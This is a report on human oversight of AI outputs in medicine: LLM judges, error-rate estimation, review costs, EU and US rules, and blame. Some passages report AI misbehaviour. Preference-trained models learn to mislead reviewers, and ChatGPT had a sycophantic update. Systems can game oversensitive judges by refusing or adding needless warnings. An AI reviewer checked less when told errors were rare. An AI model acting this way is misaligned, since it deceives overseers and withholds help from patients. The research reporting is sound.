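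Another expert needs to settle the remaining disagreements, a step called adjudication. The main ClinTraj study used the middle of the three raters' scores unless their harm scores differed by two or more points or a rater disputed a critical treatment. In those cases, a senior physician decided. Senior physicians also reviewed a random 10% of the other decisions to check whether this rule was missing cases that needed them.

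Adjudication gives developers a single label, but it can't make a doubtful case clear, so the service should also keep the original ratings. An answer that three pharmacists disagreed on is a poor training example even after a fourth has ruled on it, but it may be a good candidate for routing.

### Correcting an automatic judge

Experts can't score every answer, so developers often have an AI model apply the rubric. These automatic judges do well on narrow questions. Lopez and colleagues used them for tasks such as deciding whether a model had repeated a clinician's suggestion. When a clinician checked their work, at least 95% of the items each judge identified were correct, and each judge had found at least 96% of the items it should have identified.

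Judging harm is much harder than judging diagnoses. The AI judge in ClinTraj rated about twice as many decisions potentially unsafe as there were under the physicians' standard. Its agreement with that standard (kappa) was 0.54 on whether a final diagnosis was acceptable, but only 0.21 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe. The clinicians also agreed least with one another about harm, so no judge could have matched them all.

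Other AI judges have also been stricter than clinicians about safety. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), an AI judge rated 44% of 120 answers unsafe, while most clinicians considered only 6.7% unsafe. The judge flagged every answer that most clinicians considered unsafe, but those made up only 15% of the answers it flagged. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) also reports a judge that is stricter than clinicians, and calls this a desirable direction for an evaluation standard.

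That is reasonable if the judge only selects answers for a pharmacist to read. It is a problem if the operator reports the judge's figure as the error rate or developers train on it. Training is the bigger problem because a system can score well with an oversensitive judge by refusing questions or adding pointless warnings.

Changing the judge can also change a system's score. Buckley and colleagues had three leading models score the same responses to a set of diagnostic cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average score of 74%, GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%. An operator that switched from GPT-5 to Gemini between two tests could report a gain of 15 percentage points for a system that hadn't changed.

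One solution is to train the judge on experts' scores. Buckley and colleagues did this with a much smaller model, using between two and 46 physician-scored cases per task. On the diagnostic cases, training on 93 scored responses to two cases raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. Gemini reached 68% without this training, but on three of the five tasks the small model agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with one another. Putting five scored examples in the instructions instead was less reliable, and on one task it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%. A judge trained on experts' scores also learns the physicians' scoring habits, including any leniency.

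An operator can instead keep an imperfect judge and correct its count of harmful answers. Suppose the medication service sends 30,000 answers a month and the judge flags 3,000 as harmful, an uncorrected error rate of 10%. Pharmacists then review a random 200 of the flagged answers and a random 450 of the other 27,000. For simplicity, assume that they miss nothing.

They find 24 harmful answers in the flagged sample and four in the unflagged sample. Each flagged answer they read represents 15 flagged answers, and each unflagged one represents 60. The estimated total is 24 × 15 + 4 × 60, or 600 harmful answers, a rate of 2%. Dividing the 28 harmful answers found by the 650 answers read would give 4.3%, which is too high because flagged answers make up a larger share of the sample than of all answers.

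The second sample, drawn from the unflagged answers, adds the most uncertainty to the estimate. Each error found in it adds 60 to the estimate, so finding one more or one fewer changes the total by 10%. Reading more unflagged answers would therefore improve the estimate most. Chen and colleagues corrected their judge in essentially this way, using eight groups instead of two.

An LLM judge can agree with experts on average and still treat some patients unfairly. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends testing the judge on cases that differ only in details such as the patient's race, gender or income. It warns that training another model on a biased judge's scores can compound the bias.

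### When ratings and edits are wrong

Experts may leave a draft unedited because they didn't read it closely, so approval doesn't always mean the answer is correct. This is a problem for developers, who would like to get thousands of free training examples a day by treating every approved answer as correct and every edit as a correction.

If the medication service's pharmacist catches 12 of the day's 20 harmful errors, the 988 answers approved without correction include the other eight. Those eight are less than 1% of the approved answers, but they are the kinds of error that reviewers tend to miss. In the trial of paediatric discharge summaries, for example, doctors left most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations in the records they signed. If a model were trained on those records, most of these mistakes would be labelled as correct.

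Blind re-rating can measure how often experts approve answers that contain errors. A second expert rates a random sample of the approved answers without knowing that anyone has approved them. If the second expert finds many errors of one type, developers should not use approvals as evidence that answers are free of that type of error.

Edits are ambiguous too, because a change of substance isn't always a correction. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 713 edits to AI-drafted notes from 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine. Tests, procedures and other orders featured in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3% and medicines in 27.3%. Only 7.2% involved language style, which suggests that clinicians were mostly changing substance. In the g-AMIE study, however, reviewers' edits made the diagnosis worse more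 often than better.

One of their examples changes "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to "500 mg", which corrects an obvious error. Another changes "cramping" to "cramping at night", which adds a detail the patient may not have mentioned during the visit. A third changes "due to" to "likely due to", which makes the clinician sound less certain. If clinicians often add facts they know from elsewhere, a model trained to imitate the final notes may learn to hallucinate facts that nobody mentioned.

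Asking clinicians to label each edit as correcting a wrong fact, adding a missing fact or changing the style would help, though it takes time and the labels would be imperfect. When eight trained coders sorted the edits in this study, their agreement was only moderate, with an average kappa of 0.57.

Experts make mistakes even when they read carefully. Poursoltan and colleagues describe a study in which AI models and people extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the disagreements, the human was wrong. Developers who assumed that the people were right would have spent much of their time trying to fix correct outputs. An adjudicator should therefore settle a disagreement before anyone changes the system, preferably without knowing which answer came from the AI.

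The Decoder reports that doctors could improve the answers of OpenAI's 2024 models, but that by April 2025 the company's models scored higher on HealthBench than doctors working without AI. As models improve, experts may contribute more by writing criteria and checking sources than by writing example answers for the system to copy.

Patient outcomes can also be misleading labels. Suppose a hospital's system warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, a nurse acts, and the patient stays well. The record looks like a false alarm. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that successful interventions can make a useful model appear to be getting worse. Retraining on such records could teach the model to stop giving the warnings that work. Where it is ethical, hospitals could compare randomly chosen patients with and without the alerts to tell whether the model is getting worse or the interventions are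 working.

Answers that nobody reviews have no label, so retraining may not correct the system's confident mistakes. A random audit supplies some of the missing labels.

### When approval becomes the goal

Training on approval adds a different problem, because it rewards answers that reviewers like, and reviewers can like a wrong answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people comparing answers tended to favour those that matched the user's views and sometimes preferred a convincing false answer to a correct one.

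In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how preference training affects human review. After training, a model's answers were more convincing to people with only a few minutes to check them, but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. This is the most worrying fault of the feedback loop for sign-off, because training a system on its reviewers' approvals could lead them to approve more outputs while catching a smaller share of the errors.

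The experiment used non-experts and models that are now old. But a related failure occurred in a live product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because its automatic tests and trials with users looked good.

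A system trained on reviewers' approvals should be scored on a held-out test, a set of cases with well-established answers that developers never use for training or for choosing between versions. The people who set those answers should have more time and better sources than the reviewers did. If approval rises and the held-out score doesn't, the system has probably become more persuasive instead of more accurate. After each round of training, the service should also plant errors in reviewers' queues again to measure how many they catch, since the rate for the old version may no longer apply.

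A held-out test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers run it after every change and keep the version with the best score, they gradually fit the system to those cases. They can use one set for daily testing, keep another for release decisions, and add newly adjudicated cases from the random audit to both.

### What deployments report after launch

All of this depends on experts continuing to rate outputs after the system goes live. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch.

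Yesil concludes that oversight after launch was absent, but the review found only that none of its twelve studies reported a mechanism for it. A hospital may audit its system without describing the audit in a paper, particularly if the researchers wrote the paper soon after launch. Twelve studies is also a small sample, and the result is compatible with up to about 22% of similar studies reporting such a mechanism. The review is good evidence that published accounts rarely describe a working rating loop, but weaker evidence about what hospitals do.

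Evidence about patient outcomes is also scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices cleared in the United States to registered prospective trials. Just three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, argues that researchers now need to show how to monitor systems as well as make the case for monitoring. This includes showing which results should trigger action and how to audit a system when correct answers arrive late or for only a few cases.

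OpenAI reports that automatic monitors check ChatGPT's health responses for possible factual errors after launch, and that the share of responses with at least one flag fell by 71% in two months. The company does not say how often physicians agree with the flags or what they find in unflagged responses, so the fall could reflect fewer errors or errors that the monitors are less able to detect.

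## What each design costs

Sign-off takes expert time for every output. Continuous review usually takes less, but people also have to build the rubrics and tools and repair the faults that reviewers find. Which design takes less work overall depends on how many outputs the system produces and how many of its errors the repairs remove.

| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Reading and editing under sign-off | Every output |
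| Confirming a decision at a checkpoint | Every task |
| Delay to the user | Every output held for review, especially when reviewers can't keep up |
| Random audit | How precisely the operator wants to know the error rate |
| Rubrics, review screens and test cases | New kinds of question and large changes to the system |
| Training reviewers | The number of reviewers |
| Acting on findings | The number of separate faults |
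| Harm from escaped errors | The number of outputs, the error rate and the share of errors missed |

If the medication service grew from 1,000 answers a day to 100,000, sign-off would take 3,333 hours a day, the work of more than 400 pharmacists. An audit of 100 answers a day would still take 3.3 hours, and a single repair could correct every answer that a fault affects. For a clinic that sends 20 answers a day, sign-off takes only 40 minutes, so a rubric that takes weeks to write would be hard to justify.

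Review before release causes little delay if there are enough reviewers, and an audit after release causes none. If the 1,000 questions arrive over eight hours, pharmacists receive 125 an hour. Five pharmacists can review 150 an hour, so most patients wait a few minutes. Four can review only 120, so the queue grows by five an hour, and by closing time a new question waits about 20 minutes. With four or five pharmacists, a question sent at midnight waits until morning.

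Pharmacists who fall behind may hurry instead of letting the queue grow, and an operator that watches only the queue would not notice. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After promotion they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

### How long review takes

AI drafts can more than halve the time a doctor spends on a short, routine document. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency physicians in South Korea write discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, the physicians edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians then scored the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was produced.

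| | Written by hand | Unedited AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 69.5 seconds | – | 32 seconds |
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

Some of the saving may come from the physicians having seen each case earlier the same day. Editing made the notes more concise but lowered their scores for completeness and correctness by about a tenth of a point. These losses were no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only the first rating of each draft. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never received, and five of the six physicians deleted them, a valuable correction that is not apparent from the average scores.

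Savings in ordinary practice are smaller. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,581 clinicians at five American health systems, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, a fall of 10%, and fitted in about one more visit every two weeks, worth an estimated $167 a month in revenue. Clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to adopt a scribe, so those who expected to benefit may be overrepresented.

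A randomised trial avoids that problem. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. According to Rotenstein and colleagues, one product reduced documentation time by 9.5% and the other did not reduce it. O'Kane and colleagues report that studies with financial ties to the product showed time savings more consistently than independent studies.

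Drafted replies to patients have saved even less time. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for 919 replies by 100 physicians at a hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands. Physicians who started from a blank page took a median of 157 seconds, and those who kept at least a tenth of the draft took 153, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who used the draft wrote faster (74 seconds against 88) but read for longer first (53 seconds against 34). When physicians opened a draft and then discarded nearly all of it, as they did with 57% of opened drafts, the reply took 171 seconds.

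An earlier five-week pilot at Stanford in 2023 also found no time saving. Its 162 clinicians used the drafts for about 20% of their replies on average. Fewer than half answered surveys both before and after the pilot, and among those who did, workload scores fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. Drafts may therefore make the work less tiring without making it shorter. Both pilots used GPT-4, and newer models may write drafts that need less work.

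*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much text clinicians would change in AI-drafted replies to patients. The study drew on 146,000 patient messages and the replies to them, but used most of the messages to train models. On a test set of 100 partly synthetic messages, the best model's drafts would have reduced editing by about 26%. The study did not estimate how long the changes would take, although Dartmouth's July 2026 article about it, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reported that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would spend writing the reply.

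Using another clinician's reply as a draft would have reduced editing by only 24%, so the measure is harsh. A doctor might happily send a reply that they would have worded differently. The study is good evidence that drafts seldom match what a particular doctor would write, but weak evidence that they waste the doctor's time. It also found that models without special instructions or training asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. Reviewers would often have to correct this.

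Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that drafts help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30% of the text. He says writing from scratch may be quicker if they have to edit 75%, though nobody has tested either threshold.

### Averages and slow cases

O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 93 seconds in a Swedish health system, and the time did not fall significantly with practice. The Sanmark team started timing at the first edit, so they missed any reading before that. They also left out 138,196 notes with no recorded edits, which clinicians may have accepted, discarded or edited in another program. Several members of the team worked for the company that makes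 the scribe.

The two figures may differ partly because one is a mean and the other is a median. If nine drafts take 90 seconds each and a tenth takes half an hour, the median is 90 seconds but the mean is 4.35 minutes. An operator's total review cost depends on the mean. Such slow cases occurred in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a small pilot in palliative care, where two of 19 drafts needed more than an hour of editing and the doctors gave up on them.

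Training also takes time, though not much. The Swedish clinicians had about five hours of training and estimated that the scribe saved them two minutes a note. If that estimate is right, they recovered the training time after about 150 notes. Preparation at the Groningen hospital took more specialised work. Its team revised the instructions for each type of message three to six times and tested each version on at least 20 old messages. Six physicians then tried the system for three months before release.

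A shorter review is not a real saving if the reviewer is just checking less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, studied an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs against company filings. When told that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment did not test human reviewers, but it shows why a study of review time should also count the errors reviewers miss.

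### Why accuracy alone doesn't set the cost

Two nearly equally accurate systems can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At two minutes per review, that difference would add 3.2 hours a day for the medication service, about as much time as its 10% sample takes. A system whose confidence scores pick out its mistakes takes less time to review because fewer good answers are sent to reviewers.

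Pointing reviewers to the likely error also helps. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compared two methods in simulated reviews of US food-benefit cases. In the first, reviewers checked categories chosen by risk. The second combined those reviews with checks of specific items flagged by an AI system. Where both methods met the error target, the first cost a median of 8.0 times as much as the second if checking a flag took 2.5 minutes, and 4.2 times as much if it took ten. The difference was smaller when the simulated reviewers were better at correcting errors without flags, and with a 90% success rate the first method cost 2.5 times as much.

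*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that reviewing every output is worthwhile when checking takes much less effort than doing the work, as when software copies fields from a form. In work that depends heavily on judgement, checking can take nearly as much effort as deciding. The medical results fit this fairly well. A physician can compare a discharge note with the record in seconds, but replying to a worried patient requires the physician to decide what to say, even if a draft exists. Reviewing a g-AMIE case, which includes a diagnosis, took about 60% as long as a full text consultation.

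Review time also limits how much time a draft can save. If a task takes 90 minutes by hand and 25 minutes to review, even a perfect draft makes the expert only 3.6 times as fast. That is also the limit Lijo calculates for GPT-5 on *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. In the workflow Lijo analyses, an expert reviews each output and redoes the work if it is unsatisfactory. Many outputs failed, so the estimated speedup was only 1.12 to 1.39 times. Better models can bring the speedup closer to the limit, but raising the limit requires faster review.

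### The break-even point for the medication service

If the medication service reviews a random 10% of answers before release, 18.8 of the day's 20 harmful errors get through, compared with 8 under full sign-off. Sampling can match full sign-off only if the service uses the findings to fix the software.

Let s be the share of answers sampled, d the catch rate, and f the share of errors that repairs remove. With a sample reviewed before release, the share of the original errors that escapes is (1 − f)(1 − sd). With sign-off and no repairs, it is 1 − d. The sample lets fewer errors through when

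(1 − f)(1 − sd) < 1 − d

which is the same as

f > d(1 − s) / (1 − sd)

With s = 0.1 and d = 0.6, f must exceed 0.54/0.94, or about 57%. If pharmacists review the sample after release, they cannot stop the errors they find from reaching the patient, so the condition becomes 1 − f < 1 − d, and f must exceed 60%.

| Design | Pharmacist hours a day | Errors that escape a day |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off, no repairs | 33.3 | 8.0 |
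| 10% sample before release, no repairs | 3.3 | 18.8 |
| 10% sample before release, repairs remove 60% | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| 10% sample before release, repairs remove 80% | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 10% sample after release, repairs remove 80% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Sign-off, repairs remove 80% | 33.3 | 1.6 |

Removing 57% of errors is ambitious but may be possible, since one set of revised instructions at TORTUS removed 61% of the major errors in a small test. Success depends on how many errors share a cause. The sample would catch about 36 errors in a month, which is plenty to find the main faults if three of them cause most of the errors. But fixing those 36 would barely change the total if every error has a different cause.

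The formula assumes that pharmacists catch the same share of errors in both designs. If both groups catch 90%, repairs must remove 89% of errors. If pharmacists signing 240 answers a shift catch 40% and those auditing 100 answers a day catch 60%, repairs need to remove only 36%. It also assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that the repairs create no new ones.

The most questionable assumption is that sign-off leads to no repairs. Pharmacists who sign every answer find ten times as many errors as those who read a tenth of them, and developers could use those findings to make repairs too. With the same repairs, sign-off always lets fewer errors through, as the last row of the table shows. The advantage of sampling is that it frees 30 hours of pharmacist time a day, some of which can go toward repairs that the service could not otherwise make.

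### Adding the cost of repairs

Suppose the service finds ten faults, and each takes 40 hours to trace, repair and test. The total is 400 hours, and sampling saves that much pharmacist time in about 13 days. Developers and pharmacists are paid different wages, but repairs would have to be far more expensive to cancel the saving. Later model updates can bring faults back, so the service has to keep some of the repair budget.

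The harm to patients before the repairs work is a larger drawback. During that time, sampling lets through 10.8 more errors a day than sign-off does, or 324 over 30 days. If the repairs then remove 80% of errors, sampling lets through 4.2 fewer a day than sign-off did, and it takes 76 days to offset the earlier extra errors. If they remove 60%, just above the break-even point, it takes almost two years.

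The service can avoid those extra errors by keeping sign-off until new testing shows the repairs work, much as Utah planned to do with prescription renewals. Keeping sign-off takes 900 more pharmacist hours over the 30 days than sampling, or about 2.8 hours for each additional error stopped.

Lijo proposes a similar calculation for deciding whether a faster method is worth its extra errors, which divides the time saved by the number of additional errors that escape. Here, 1,800 minutes divided by 10.8 gives 167 minutes, or the same 2.8 hours. Before any repairs, sampling is therefore worthwhile only if an escaped error leads to less than 2.8 hours of extra work, or the equivalent in money or injury. A harmful medication error could easily exceed that limit, and a single hospital admission certainly would.

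Repairs increase the review time needed to stop each error because they leave fewer errors to find. After repairs remove 80% of errors, returning from the sample to full sign-off would take the same 30 extra hours a day but stop only 2.2 more errors, which is about 14 hours of review per error. That may still be a good use of pharmacists' time if the remaining errors are serious, but the service could probably stop more of them by using those hours to review the riskiest answers.

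### When a rare fatal error justifies reading everything

Patients with arthritis usually take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. If an AI gives 1,000 answers a day and one in 100,000 tells a patient to take it daily, this happens about once every 100 days. Reviewers who check a random 10% of answers and catch 60% of the errors in them would stop one such error every four and a half years on average, by which time about 16 other patients would have received the same advice. Removing 80% of ordinary errors would not protect these patients if this error remained.

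Sign-off would stop 60% of the fatal answers and take about 5,600 pharmacist hours for each one stopped. At $80 an hour, that is about $440,000. US federal agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so sign-off on every answer would easily be worth it. With these figures, it would be worth it unless fatal errors were rarer than about one in two million answers.

That calculation assumes that the pharmacist notices fatal errors as often as ordinary ones. If the catch rate were 16%, as it was for the junior clinicians checking GPT-4o's hallucinations, sign-off would stop being worth it at about one in 600,000. The calculation also assumes that nobody can tell in advance which answers are dangerous. If staff know that methotrexate is a risk and the service gets 50 questions about it a day, a pharmacist can review all the answers in 100 minutes. A software rule that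 holds any answer recommending daily methotrexate would take even less time, but someone has to think of the danger first, so reading every answer is most valuable for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

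## Who is responsible when an approved output causes harm

Suppose the medication service's software wrongly tells a patient to take methotrexate every day, a pharmacist approves the answer, and the patient dies. The pharmacist signed off on the answer, but the company that runs the service decided how many answers the pharmacist had to read, and the developer built the software. How much blame the pharmacist deserves depends partly on the purpose of the sign-off.

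### What a signature provides

A signature can provide error detection, authority and accountability. Error detection means someone looks for mistakes before the patient acts on them. Authority means the person making the decision is entitled to make it. Accountability means someone has to explain the decision afterwards and bear the consequences, such as paying compensation or losing a licence.

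A low catch rate doesn't by itself defeat the case for sign-off, because catch rates measure only error detection. Some decisions have no single right answer for a reviewer to check against. An 80-year-old woman with arthritis may accept a higher risk of stomach bleeding from a painkiller that lets her walk to the shops. A model can estimate the risk, but the choice is hers, with advice from someone licensed to give it. Even software that never made a factual error would lack that licence, and a professional body couldn't discipline it, and a court couldn't make it explain the advice to her family.

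A signature alone isn't enough for either authority or accountability. A pharmacist who approves an answer without thinking about it hasn't really decided anything. Accountability doesn't require a reviewer, because a company could promise to compensate every patient its answers harm, and it could probably pay more than a pharmacist. The case for an individual's signature is therefore strongest when the decision needs professional judgement and the professional has time to exercise it.

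### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the Act's rule on human oversight, as amended in July 2026. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The developer can build these measures into the system or specify them for the operator to carry out.

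The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example from the medication service |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | The pharmacist knows that it confuses drugs with similar names |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | The pharmacist knows that a fluent draft makes a wrong dose easier to miss |
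| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The pharmacist knows what a "90% confidence" label refers to |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | The pharmacist can discard the draft and write a different answer |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | The pharmacist can halt all answers about methotrexate |

Sign-off depends mainly on clause (d), while clauses (a) and (e) fit continuous review at least as well. The article doesn't require anyone to approve each output or set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Clause (b) may achieve the least, because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. The word "effectively" in the first paragraph could matter more if regulators read it as requiring evidence that overseers notice errors, but the text doesn't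 specify how to measure effectiveness.

The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before an operator acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where people can lose their liberty because of a false match.

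Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the amendment postponed it. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

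The amendment also weakened a related duty that already applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that companies previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to help staff develop that understanding, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### When a person's part is too small to count

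The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. With limited exceptions, Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. A company can avoid the rule by having a person make the decision, so it matters how much that person really does.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, sets out a test for human involvement in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. It starts from EU guidelines that forbid companies to escape the rule on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". An employee who routinely applies a computer's profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant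 data.

The AEPD asks whether the reviewer has enough authority, training, independence and means. A prison officer who must pass on an algorithm's prediction of reoffending unchanged has no authority over it. A reviewer whose employer limits how many decisions staff may dispute lacks independence. Means include time, and the AEPD gives the example of someone who has to review 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, or 21 pages a minute. The medication service's pharmacist has two minutes for one short answer, which is far better, but would still lack adequate means if the screen didn't show the patient's kidney function.

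The test has no minimum override rate, which is sensible because a reviewer of a very good system should rarely override it. Planting errors in the outputs would give better evidence of whether reviewers influence the results. A company whose reviewers approved nearly all of the planted errors would struggle to argue that they do.

Human sign-off at the end of a process may not be enough to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions (Article 22). In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score is an automated decision if another company relies on the score decisively. The score could therefore fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signed every refusal.

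The rule may change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of a wider reform. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise from April that would keep the prohibition and its limited exceptions. It would also clarify the exception for contracts, so that a company could automate a decision even if a person could have made it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that member states had agreed on their position but that negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament settled its own.

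### Medicare's six-state pilot

Some US state laws reserve certain decisions for licensed professionals. A California law that took effect in January 2025 allows only licensed physicians or other competent licensed health professionals to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An Illinois law from August 2025 bars therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates.

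Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has a similar rule in a pilot called WISeR. The pilot began in January 2026 in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, and will run until the end of 2031, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Providers there who want assurance that Medicare will pay for certain treatments must ask in advance, and private companies use AI to evaluate the requests. EFF, a digital-rights group that has sued for records about the pilot, notes that CMS requires a qualified clinician to review every denial.

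This rule requires sign-off only for denials. The software can recommend approval without a clinician's agreement, which makes sense if a wrong denial does more harm than a wrong approval. The rule clearly provides authority, because a clinician makes the final decision, but it is much less certain that it catches wrong denials. EFF points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. CMS also pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews prevent, so a reviewer who overturns a denial costs the employer money. That arrangement is weak by the AEPD's standard of independence.

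It is also unclear how well the pilot provides accountability. A report from the Office of Senator Cantwell quotes a Washington state health system whose physicians complained that WISeR gave "no explanation" for denying care they had delivered for years. Nobody has shown how many of the denials were wrong, but a doctor who doesn't know the reason for a denial can't easily challenge it, whoever signed it.

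CMS could measure the errors. Kiowa County Press' *Medicare’s new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers* describes a federal investigation, published in 2022, which found that private Medicare plans should have granted 13% of the requests for advance approval that they denied. The figure predates WISeR and doesn't isolate the effect of AI, but the same method would work here. Independent physicians could re-examine a random sample of denials without knowing what the software had recommended.

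Supporters of WISeR also have a serious argument, because Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on care that did patients little or no good. An audit would show how many people lose useful care when WISeR cuts that spending. Think Global Health reported that by mid-2026, members of Congress were asking CMS for more data.

### Oversight as a reason to launch

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that such policies can do harm. He cited evidence that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and overriding only its bad advice. He argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. Officials can justify adopting a flawed or controversial system by saying that a person will check it, and the agency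 and the vendor can blame that person when it fails.

This could happen with the medication service. Suppose the company would not send out 20 harmful answers a day without review, but launches because a pharmacist will sign every answer. The pharmacist stops 12 of the 20, so patients receive eight harmful answers a day that they would not have received if the company had kept working on the software. They also receive 980 correct answers a day, so launching may still be the right decision. The company should have to defend that decision with evidence about both numbers, not by saying that a pharmacist signs each answer.

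Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

The AI Act doesn't treat oversight as a substitute for a sound system, which answers part of Green's objection. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and risk management. The practical worry remains, because it is easier to show a regulator a pharmacist and a stop button than to show that few errors get through. Green's argument is also weaker when an operator adds oversight to a system it would have released anyway, since the pharmacist's 12 corrections a day are then a pure gain.

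### Blame and control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation. Naughton, in *Moral crumple zones*, applies the idea to the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

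The Uber case shows why blame is hard to divide. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators concluded that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers, and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Uber had given the driver the job of monitoring an automated system, which Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier as something people do badly. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

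Medicine could put physicians in a similar position. Ashoo quotes a 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, under which the physician "should be held accountable for any harms that occur" from using AI. The Federation accepts in the same policy that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* calls the governance work left to individual clinicians "a hefty burden" and cites growing evidence that they are poorly prepared for it.

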